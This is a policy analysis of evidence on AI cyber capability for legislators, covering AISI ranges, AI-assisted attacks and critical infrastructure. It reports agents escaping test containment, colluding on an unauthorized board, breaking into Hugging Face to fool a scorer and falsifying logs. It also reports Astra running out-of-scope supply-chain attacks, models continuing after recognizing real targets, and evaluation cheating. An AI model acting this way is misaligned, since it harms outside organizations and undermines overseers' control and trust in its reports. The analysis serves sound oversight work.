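Repeated attempts matter for safeguards too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each rewording of a request had an independent 8.5 percent chance of getting through, a user who tried five rewordings would have a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more for accounts it considers high-risk, which should lower the odds for a user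 who keeps trying. Regulators should therefore ask developers what happens after a refusal, as well as what the refusal rate is.

### The length of task a model can do

AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon, the length of task at which a model would succeed 80 percent of the time. It measures length by how long a human expert would need for each individual challenge, using timed experts for over a third of the tasks and estimates for the rest. It then calculates the horizon from the model's success rates across the whole set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes of human working time. That figure applies only to tasks like AISI's, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task.

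In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024 (AISI, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). The length would grow to about 2.8 times its starting value in one year and 8 times in two years at the slower rate, or about 5.9 times and 34 times at the faster rate. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers at least a year to publish their first safety frameworks, so if the February trend held, models could do tasks nearly six times as long by the time the frameworks were published.

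Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks could not show which. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Without longer tasks, AISI couldn't tell where the model would start to fail.

The trend before Mythos is more reliable, because leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also used METR's results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, which draw on related skills.

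The computing budget is a bigger problem for writing a time horizon into law. AISI caps the budget at a low level so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it says this understates what recent models can do. Without the cap, they succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. In a later study, AISI found that raising such caps also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. A threshold such as "tasks that take an expert eight hours" would mean little unless the regulator also fixed the budget and the required success rate. An attacker who can fail without consequence also needs less than 80 percent reliability.

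### A network built to resist

AISI wrote in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy, and it began building harder ones. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from the US security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route to success planted by its designers. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

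On December 1, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had. The table sets the results beside those for The Last Ones.

| Range and model | Complete successes | Computing | Defenses | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | No active defenders | Not stated |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | No active defenders | Not stated |
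| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens | No active defenders | Not stated |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra (December) | 11 of 11 completed runs | Median $429 | Automated protection, no security team | Off |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 12 of 12 | Median 73.1 million tokens, $168 | Automated protection, no security team | Off |

An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within a single generation. Twelve successes in twelve are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent, but even at that rate an attacker would usually succeed on the first try.

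A setup error made the test easier than AISI intended. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than an outsider would have, although they still had no login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test differed from a real company's network. AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest updates, and the network was small, with no real users, cloud services or legacy systems. All runs took place without internet access, which probably made the task harder.

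The simulation's most important omission is a security team. The median run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which would give a competent team a long time to notice the attack. But many small utilities have nobody watching at night, so the simulation may be fairly realistic for them.

AISI calls these attacks autonomous because nobody helped the models during them. But a person chose the target and set the goal, so for a bill's purposes, Zero Energy is evidence about human-directed attacks in which the model carries out every step. It does not measure uplift, because AISI did not compare human attackers with and without the model.

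### Would a model attack without being asked?

In September 2026, AISI published results from a separate test of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated security exercise, with the model's cyber classifiers (programs that block dangerous activity) switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of the exercise, meaning it got malicious code into software that other people rely on. The rate was 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

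AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as approval. A developer that relies on a model asking before it acts therefore needs a person to answer the request.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI said in its launch announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of figures may be accurate, since they come from different tests. But a regulator who saw only OpenAI's figures would have thought the newer model much safer on this point, which is a good argument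 for requiring outside tests.

AISI says the main limitation of its findings is simulation awareness. A model that sees signs of a simulation may behave differently because it suspects a test or thinks the harm isn't real. The 29.2 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often Astra would do this on the open internet. AISI said only that its doing so there was "possible".

Giving models real internet access makes a test more realistic but puts outsiders at risk. According to OpenAI, AISI gave agents this access in an earlier set of tests so that they could download tools and work more like human attackers. AISI found that agents went beyond the permitted scope in 10 of the 122 runs. A bill that requires realistic testing should therefore also require the tester to contain the model.

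### The sceptics and the evaluators

The usual objection to all these results is that a laboratory success is not a real attack. After the first Mythos results, Jowers (2026) made a version of this objection in *Mythos or mirage*, a post for the security firm Airbus Protect. He wrote that enthusiasm for each new wave of AI in security usually comes before a "sobering reality check". He was right that vendors exaggerate, but AISI doesn't sell the models it tests, and within seven months it reported success on a much harder range.

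A more specific objection is that the models started with a foothold. Mathur distinguishes breaking into an organization from starting inside it, and neither range tests breaking in. AISI accepts this and plans a version of Zero Energy with one starting position outside the network and one inside. It also says that a real attacker would have to get past safeguards and either avoid a security team or act faster than it.

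Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, similarly conceded in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The NCSC warned that the newest models could breach some British companies without human help.

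AISI's main reply is that its results are "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is convincing as a statement about ability, since a larger budget, better supporting software or a person steering the model could all improve the results. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that tests often underestimate what determined attackers can do when they combine a model with their existing tools. But the results are not a floor on success against real companies, because the missing security team and the better starting position made the test easier, and nobody knows whether a real attacker's extra resources would make up for those differences.

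Tests with active defenders could reduce that uncertainty. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one design in which AI attackers face the same network with and without AI defenders. The difference in the attackers' success shows how much the defense helps. AISI has said it plans to add active defenses to its own ranges.

In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the test was meant to measure, so anyone who relies on a success rate should ask whether the evaluators checked how the model succeeded.

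The sceptics' strongest point is that ability is only one part of risk. When AISI published its first trends report in December 2025, the UK government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the report was neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk. Jackson and colleagues argue that the same ability may be manageable or intolerable depending on the setting's defenses and attackers. They recommend replacing yes-or-no cut-offs with estimated probabilities that evaluators update as evidence arrives. That is sound advice for a regulator, but it is harder to use in a statute because developers have to know whether a duty applies to them.

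The sceptics have predicted the timing poorly. In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues wrote that the automated takeover of a fully patched, well-protected company network was unlikely and would need several further advances. By December two models had done something close to this in simulation, and AISI's own forecast had also proved wrong.

A findings clause that cites these tests should give their date and conditions. An accurate version would read, "In tests published in December 2026, two models with their safeguards off took control of a simulated hardened company network in every completed run, with no security team opposing them." Writing only that "AI models can break into hardened networks" would overstate the results. The results support a duty to test models before release and to protect their weights from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards. They offer less support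 for restricting the public version of a model, which has its safeguards on.

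## Reading the record of real attacks and accidents

Tests don't show whether anyone uses these abilities against live targets, what they gain, or whether the victims notice. Real incidents provide some of the answers. In some, people used a model to attack an organization. In others, a model broke into an outside organization while its developer was testing it, although nobody wanted it to.

A bill needs different clauses for attacks and accidents, so a drafter should sort incidents before counting them. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, by the security company Tenable, counts seven incidents between November 2025 and August 2026, but it combines AI systems that people deployed for hacking with systems that escaped containment. A sponsor who quoted the total as "seven AI attacks" would overstate the case for either clause.

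### People using AI to attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of a state using AI to hack. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, published its report that November, and attributed the attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's Claude model against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. The intruders took login credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data, and they apparently passed lasting access to other teams. Anthropic did not estimate the damage.

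Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work independently. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of activity, so the figure measures the model's share of the labor but is little guide to which steps mattered most. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of what to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, which the person spent deciding whether the attack would go ahead.

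GTG-1002 was therefore a human-directed attack. Anthropic described it as "largely executed without human intervention at scale", which is fair in the sense that AI did most of the work. But in a findings clause, the same words would suggest that no human directed the attack.

The model also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A drafter shouldn't rely on that obstacle lasting, since the campaign took place more than a year before AISI's Zero Energy results.

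Critics objected that Anthropic published no technical indicators, such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that other security teams could look for in their own records. It also named no victims. Outsiders therefore can't use the report to check the attribution to China, the number of break-ins or the 80 to 90 percent figure. The group relied mostly on common open-source tools, which may have left fewer distinctive traces, but its operators must still have connected from some internet address. The basic story is credible, partly because it is embarrassing for Anthropic, whose product was used for the hacking, but the percentage deserves less weight.

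By late 2026 the evidence no longer depended on one AI company. On November 13 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out the stages of an intrusion. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI said attackers had used it since at least August against organizations in energy, health care, government, finance and other sectors. Some attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The FBI linked the tool to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which intruders took personal information on about 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike separately reported that a Chinese group had used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

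ARTEX has no model of its own, so attackers connect it to one. The FBI found that they mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, for their low cost and lack of visible guardrails. Duties on American developers would therefore do little about most of these attacks. ARTEX's author took the code down on October 8, but copies kept spreading.

Accounts differ on the harm in another ARTEX case. In October, attackers compromised customers of a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise. The Vanguard USA reports that this gave them access to more than 2,250 downstream organizations. An FBI post quoted in The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) mentions only attempts to log in to them. Until the FBI clarifies whether the attackers gained access, a sponsor should cite only the attempts.

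The Blaze also describes a November threat report in which Google said attackers were using models to study security updates, work out which flaw each update fixes, and attack organizations that hadn't installed it, in some cases "without human intervention". Installing updates faster would counter much of this.

On November 30 CISA added its own warning about ARTEX and similar tools. It said it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organizations, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). This is probably the best public evidence that attackers use AI agents against American infrastructure operators, because CISA responded to the incidents itself and doesn't sell AI models. But MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* points out that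 CISA gave no count and didn't identify the federal agencies affected. There could have been a dozen incidents or a thousand, and an attack on a power company may get no further than its email.

CISA also said that these tools let attackers work faster and against more organizations, but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Florian Roth, of the security company Nextron Systems, says in Help Net Security's article that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, but agents can examine everyone closely. If he is right, the main effect so far is a larger number of ordinary break-ins, which a bill that requires one enormous incident may not count.

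The evidence on operational technology is thinner. On August 19 five federal agencies warned of AI-assisted attacks on Siemens S7 controllers, small computers that run industrial equipment. CISA called this "an active threat", according to ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'*. The agencies did not name the attackers, and SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* quotes them describing disruption and equipment damage as possible. The warning is evidence that people are using AI to target such equipment, but it doesn't establish that they have caused physical harm.

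### Models that broke into outside systems during tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with some of their usual safeguards off. The agents got around restrictions meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production "workers", which process datasets, and gained full control of at least one machine. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

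Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and hire outside investigators. When it published this account on July 16, it was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. Neither company's account estimates the financial cost of the damage.

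OpenAI brought in two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and their written reasoning shows they realized the attack was out of scope.

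The explanation of their motive changed during the investigation. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) said that the models had wanted the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that even this gained them nothing, because the scorer never made the check they were trying to pass. A sponsor who based a findings clause on the first week's statements would have got the motive wrong.

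The outside investigation had limits too. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, concentrated on the week of the attack, and did not verify OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although they said they had noted any removal important to their conclusions. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they assessed, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. Investigators therefore can't assume such logs are complete and accurate. METR has said that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

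OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5 responders found that someone had taken control of an internal server, and they took it offline, but testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed these signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response.

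OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organizations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Four runs affected the same company, where the model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to reach more of that company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

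Six runs with break-ins out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate doesn't measure how often a model will attack a real company when it has the opportunity, because many of the runs may never have led the model to a real system. Even at this rate, a developer that carried out 300,000 runs would expect break-ins in about 13 of them.

Human error played a larger part here than at OpenAI. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, so they mostly mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Anthropic classifies the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to do what their developers intend. That classification is convincing for most of the runs, but less so for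 the four by Claude Opus 4.7, which recognized that the company was real and continued. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion, though one run is weak evidence that newer models behave better.

The Australian case began with a research task, not a hacking test. On June 18 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine for an internal evaluation when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, denied it some information. The agent found a way in. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that it also wrote files to an internal server. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively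 minor".

OpenAI took 54 days to discover the break-in and another 30 to report it, by emailing a public mailbox. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts". A government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence. Although the harm was small, the incident matters for drafting because a containment duty that covered only cybersecurity tests would not have applied to it.

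### Who noticed the break-ins

| Incident | Break-in | First to notice | When the victims knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Start date not published | Anthropic, mid-September 2025 | Anthropic notified victims "as appropriate" during its response |
| Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | OpenAI, August 11 | September 10 |
| Anthropic's tests | April 2026 onward | Anthropic, by July 24 | July 27 for two of the three |
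| Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | Hugging Face, by July 16 | By July 16 |

The two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed the intrusions. The Australian government hadn't noticed its intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Hugging Face detected its intruders but couldn't tell whose model they were using. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

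This record supports the argument that developers have information nobody else does. It also shows that a developer can have that information in its logs without having read them. Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, until another company's disclosure prompted a search.

### Has any of this been catastrophic?

None of the published accounts of these incidents reports a death, an injury, or a loss anywhere near $1 billion, a threshold in several US texts. To reach that sum, the South Korean data thefts would have had to cost about $15,000 for each of the 67,000 people affected, and CrowdStrike's 140 breaches about $7 million each.

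That doesn't prove that no AI-enabled attack has ever done so much damage. Most of the accounts include no cost estimate. If an attack slows down a hospital and a patient dies weeks later, people may not connect the death to the attack, let alone to a model. A sponsor can accurately say that no catastrophe appears in these public accounts, but shouldn't claim that one has or hasn't happened.

The harm done is also a poor guide to the harm that was possible. At Hugging Face, the agents gained administrator-level control of part of the company's production systems and used it to look for clues about a test. Someone with the same access and worse intentions could have destroyed data or tried to tamper with models that other organizations download. That potential for damage is the best reason to agree with OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot". The incident shows that the agents could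 get the access, but not that a model would choose to do serious damage with it.

### What the record leaves out

A developer can see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic acknowledged this limit when describing GTG-1002, but still suggested that the case probably reflected how attackers use other companies' models. Someone who connects ARTEX to a downloaded model leaves no trace in Anthropic's or OpenAI's records. Developers' reports are therefore most informative about attackers who chose a closely watched American service, and the FBI's findings suggest that many attackers choose something else.

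Even when an attacker uses such a service, the account may belong to someone else. Amazon reported in November that ARTEX users were stealing access keys to AI models on a large scale and using them to pay for the computing needed to find more. The developer would at first see only an innocent customer's account.

Other sources have different gaps. Amazon's evidence came from decoy computers, which catch attackers who scan widely but miss those who carefully choose one victim. Help Net Security notes that the current tools favor speed over stealth, so defenders probably find a larger share of attacks that use them than of quiet ones.

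Many victims don't disclose attacks, and some never detect them. Hugging Face was unusual in publishing an account within days. Small utilities are among the least likely to notice an attack. John Watters, of the security company iCounter, told SC Media that a typical Midwestern water utility has one IT person covering everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. The 2022 reporting law that Leiserson wants implemented would fill part of the gap in the record.

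It is also hard to tell whether AI was involved. Anthropic could read the requests GTG-1002 sent to its model, but a victim usually has to infer AI use from the speed and pattern of an attack, and ordinary automated scripts are fast too. For example, The Blaze's article on AI agents mentions a November attack on JPMorgan Chase but concedes that nobody has confirmed AI played a part. A findings clause shouldn't cite a case with that little evidence of AI involvement.

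Confirming that an attacker used AI doesn't show how much the AI helped. If the tools exploit the same weaknesses as before, as CISA says, a patient human could have broken into some of the same organizations without AI. Unreported attacks make the total look too low, and loosely attributing attacks to AI can make its contribution look too high. These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different quantities.

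The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's November 2025 report covered one group, and its September 2026 misuse report lists 37 numbered groups. The later report covers misuse in general, so the two counts don't show a 37-fold increase in hacking. A law that required developers to report incidents would push the count up again, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

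## Judging the threat to power, water and other critical infrastructure

CISA's November warning did not specify how far attackers using AI agents got inside infrastructure operators. An attacker who controls an operator's office computers still has to change what a physical machine does, or frighten the operator into stopping it, to cut off supply.

The second route has already interrupted supply. In May 2021 criminals encrypted business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries close to half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Investigators found no sign that the criminals had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the line for five days as a precaution, and filling stations ran out of fuel. After an attack like this, the owner can restart once it trusts its systems again, whereas damaged machinery can take far longer to replace.

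### From the office to the pumps

Suppose an attacker controls a water company's office computers and wants to cut off the water supply. In a well-run utility, the machines that run the plant are on a separate control network with few, closely guarded links to the office. Many utilities have more links than they realise, because staff and contractors want to work remotely.

Past that boundary the equipment is unfamiliar. Controllers operate the pumps and breakers, often using their manufacturer's own protocols, and some plants run devices several decades old. An intruder who can send commands still has to know what they will do: which valve feeds which tank, how long the tank takes to empty, and what combination of settings would break something. Much of that knowledge is specific to one site.

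Safety systems are another obstacle. These are separate controllers that shut a process down when, for example, pressure leaves a safe range. Mechanical devices that use no software, such as relief valves, back them up. If an attack still causes an outage, staff can often shorten it by driving to the site and running the equipment by hand, provided the utility still has people who know how.

The attacker's aim determines how many of these barriers matter. Someone who wants to stop a pump for an hour may need no knowledge of the process and may never trigger a safety system, but causing an explosion or a month-long blackout requires overcoming nearly all the barriers.

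### What the best-known attacks took

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. A 2020 US indictment attributed the attack to officers of Russia's military intelligence agency. The hackers had been in the companies' networks for at least six months, collecting passwords and studying the control systems. On the day of the attack, they took over operators' workstations and opened breakers at dozens of substations, then disabled equipment to slow the recovery and flooded a call centre with calls. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours.

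A year later the same group hit a transmission substation near Kyiv with malware that could issue commands in the grid's own protocols. The attack again followed months of access, and it cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption for a little over an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, later argued that the hackers had also meant to damage equipment. In his reconstruction, they tried to disable protective devices so that the damage would occur when operators restored power, but made mistakes in the code.

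The hackers behind Triton, malware found at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, also failed at the last stage. They first entered the company's network in 2014, according to press reports, and later reached the plant's safety controllers. They tried to reprogram the controllers, which could have left the plant running through a dangerous fault. But an error in their code made the controllers shut the plant down safely, and the shutdown exposed the intrusion.

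In February 2024 CISA, the NSA and the FBI said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some American infrastructure operators' office networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that it was preparing to disrupt those companies' operational technology in a crisis. At a small electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, the group stayed for more than 300 days and took information about the layout of the grid. It has caused no publicly known outage.

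In the three completed attacks, skilled state teams spent months or years preparing and caused only hours of disruption. In two of them, the attackers' own errors seem to have prevented worse harm. This is a reason for caution about claims that catastrophe is easy to cause. But the teams spent much of their time finding routes to their targets, studying unfamiliar systems and writing code for them, and AI can plausibly speed up all three.

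### Attacks that needed little skill

Over two days in late July 2026, intruders hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then said that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since July 27. The Hacker News (2026) reports that all of these incidents involved two models of internet-facing controller from one manufacturer. The intruders changed passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment. Some systems lost pressure or flooded.

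The controllers were on the public internet, so the attackers didn't need to go through the office network. In MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*, Bill Wright of the technology company Everpure said that exposed controllers and default passwords "may have been enough". CISA warned that even careful utilities might have unrecorded mobile modems that a supplier had installed.

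The effects were real but brief. In Braham, Minnesota, the attack stopped the town's well and treatment plant. According to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, staff isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, and the town's water tower normally holds about two days' supply. Plymouth found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations and ran those sites by hand. Utilities elsewhere issued boil-water notices, but the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* notes that officials reported no evidence of unsafe drinking water.

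According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), US intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible for the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion. Officials did not attribute the attacks to AI. A sponsor who cites them in support of a frontier AI bill would be citing attacks that, as far as anyone has shown, worked without a frontier model.

At least one organization found altered control programs at several sites. A CISA advisory of July 22 had already warned that Iranian hackers were changing such programs so that a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators, as The Philadelphia Inquirer also reported. These changes are more worrying than the lockouts because manual operation helps only if someone knows that something is wrong.

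### The direct evidence on AI

Few public tests measure how well AI performs on industrial systems. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes the subject as "largely unexplored" and reports that an AI agent ranked in the top ten during a 48-hour contest run by Dragos. The contestants analysed malware, network traffic and software from industrial settings. These tasks mostly test investigative skills, so the ranking is weak evidence that the agent could stop a pump.

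AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, comes closer. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but AISI cautioned that this was weak evidence of the model's ability with operational technology, because the model got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. GPT-5.5 got stuck there too, according to The Decoder. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in May, so it got past both the IT and the industrial sections. This is the best public evidence that a model can carry an attack through to industrial controls.

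But this evidence comes from a small simulation that AISI left undefended, as it did The Last Ones. A seven-step simulation can't reproduce the peculiarities of a real plant, or an operator who notices a strange reading and goes to check. AISI's harder December range, Zero Energy, doesn't fill this gap because it represents a research company rather than a plant.

The clearest real case comes from Monterrey, Mexico, where an unknown attacker broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility in January 2026. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker asked Anthropic's Claude to survey the network but did not tell it to look for industrial systems. Claude still identified a server that linked the office to the plant's monitoring and control systems, classified it as a valuable target, read the manufacturer's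 documentation and compiled lists of likely passwords. The automated login attempts failed, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

Dragos concluded that current models add no new abilities specific to industrial systems, but make those systems more visible to intruders already in the office network. It had seen no evidence that the attacker knew much about operational technology or had meant to target it. A criminal who would once have stolen the customer records and left may now learn that they can reach the pumps. Dragos sells industrial monitoring, so its advice to buy more of it deserves some skepticism. Its central finding doesn't especially help its sales, though, because a more frightening one would probably sell more.

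In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the NSA, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA said attackers were using AI to write scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, that can read and change a Siemens controller's memory and program. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but published no comparison showing how large the reduction was. They judged that the attackers were probably still doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption. The targeted models include safety controllers, the kind of device the Triton hackers had attacked. According to TechCentral.ie, Siemens said the warning involved no new vulnerabilities, only new techniques for exploiting possible misconfigurations.

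| Barrier | Evidence that AI lowers it | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Separate control network | Claude found the link in Monterrey but couldn't get through; Mythos Preview completed an undefended range | A well-guarded boundary at a working utility |
| Unusual equipment | Attackers use AI to write scripts for common Siemens controllers | Rare, very old or custom-built devices |
| Knowledge of the process | Claude recognised what the Monterrey server was for | Whether a model can work out which change would damage a particular plant |
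| Safety systems | Attackers are targeting safety controllers with AI-written scripts, with no reported success | Defeating a safety system and its mechanical backups |
| Manual operation | None in these cases | Deceiving or locking out staff for days |

There is less evidence about the barriers further down the table, which are the ones that separate a short interruption from lasting damage. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of frontier AI and infrastructure risk by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, identifies a related problem with the research. AI security researchers often assume controlled test environments and systems they can inspect, whereas operators run old equipment continuously and have little time for testing. The survey reviews existing work and adds no new measurements, but it gives good reason not to assume that a laboratory success rate would hold at a working plant.

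### Is modest ability enough?

Gary Barlet, of the security company Illumio, told SC Media that expecting a local water district to defend itself against automated attacks "simply isn't a fair fight". Local plants often lack the money and knowledge to install updates, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks on its water* (2026). The July attacks support this view, since changing a password was enough to take control away from a utility.

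Engineers who argue that these attacks require expertise can point to Triton, where a capable team with years of access still made an error in the final stage. A model's ability to write code for a controller doesn't mean it can predict how a particular refinery will behave, and an attacker can't easily practice on one.

Both sides have evidence, but for different outcomes. Attackers with modest ability can interrupt service at a poorly defended utility for a few hours, but no public evidence shows that they can cause lasting damage or a regional blackout.

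The first reading is awkward for a frontier AI bill, however. If default passwords are enough, the attacker hardly needs a frontier model, and uplift at that utility is small. AI would mainly increase the number of victims, as with ARTEX. Uplift per target is probably greater where the plant has some protection and the intruder lacks industrial knowledge, as in Monterrey. No public measurement of uplift exists for the best-defended sites, where the harm could be greatest.

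### A water utility and a grid operator

Bills and speeches often list critical infrastructure sectors together, though the same intrusion can have very different effects in each. When Representative Josh Gottheimer promoted mandatory model reviews in November, he spoke of protecting water systems, hospitals, electric grids and local governments, MeriTalk reports.

A small water utility is easy to break into, but it fails slowly because its tower stores water, and its pumps serve only one town. It is also lightly regulated. RedState's *Iran-Linked Hackers Are Targeting America's Water Systems* (2026), an article on a conservative commentary site, points out that the EPA has no authority under the Safe Drinking Water Act to impose cybersecurity standards. In 2023 the agency tried to have states check cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the instruction after state attorneys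 general sued.

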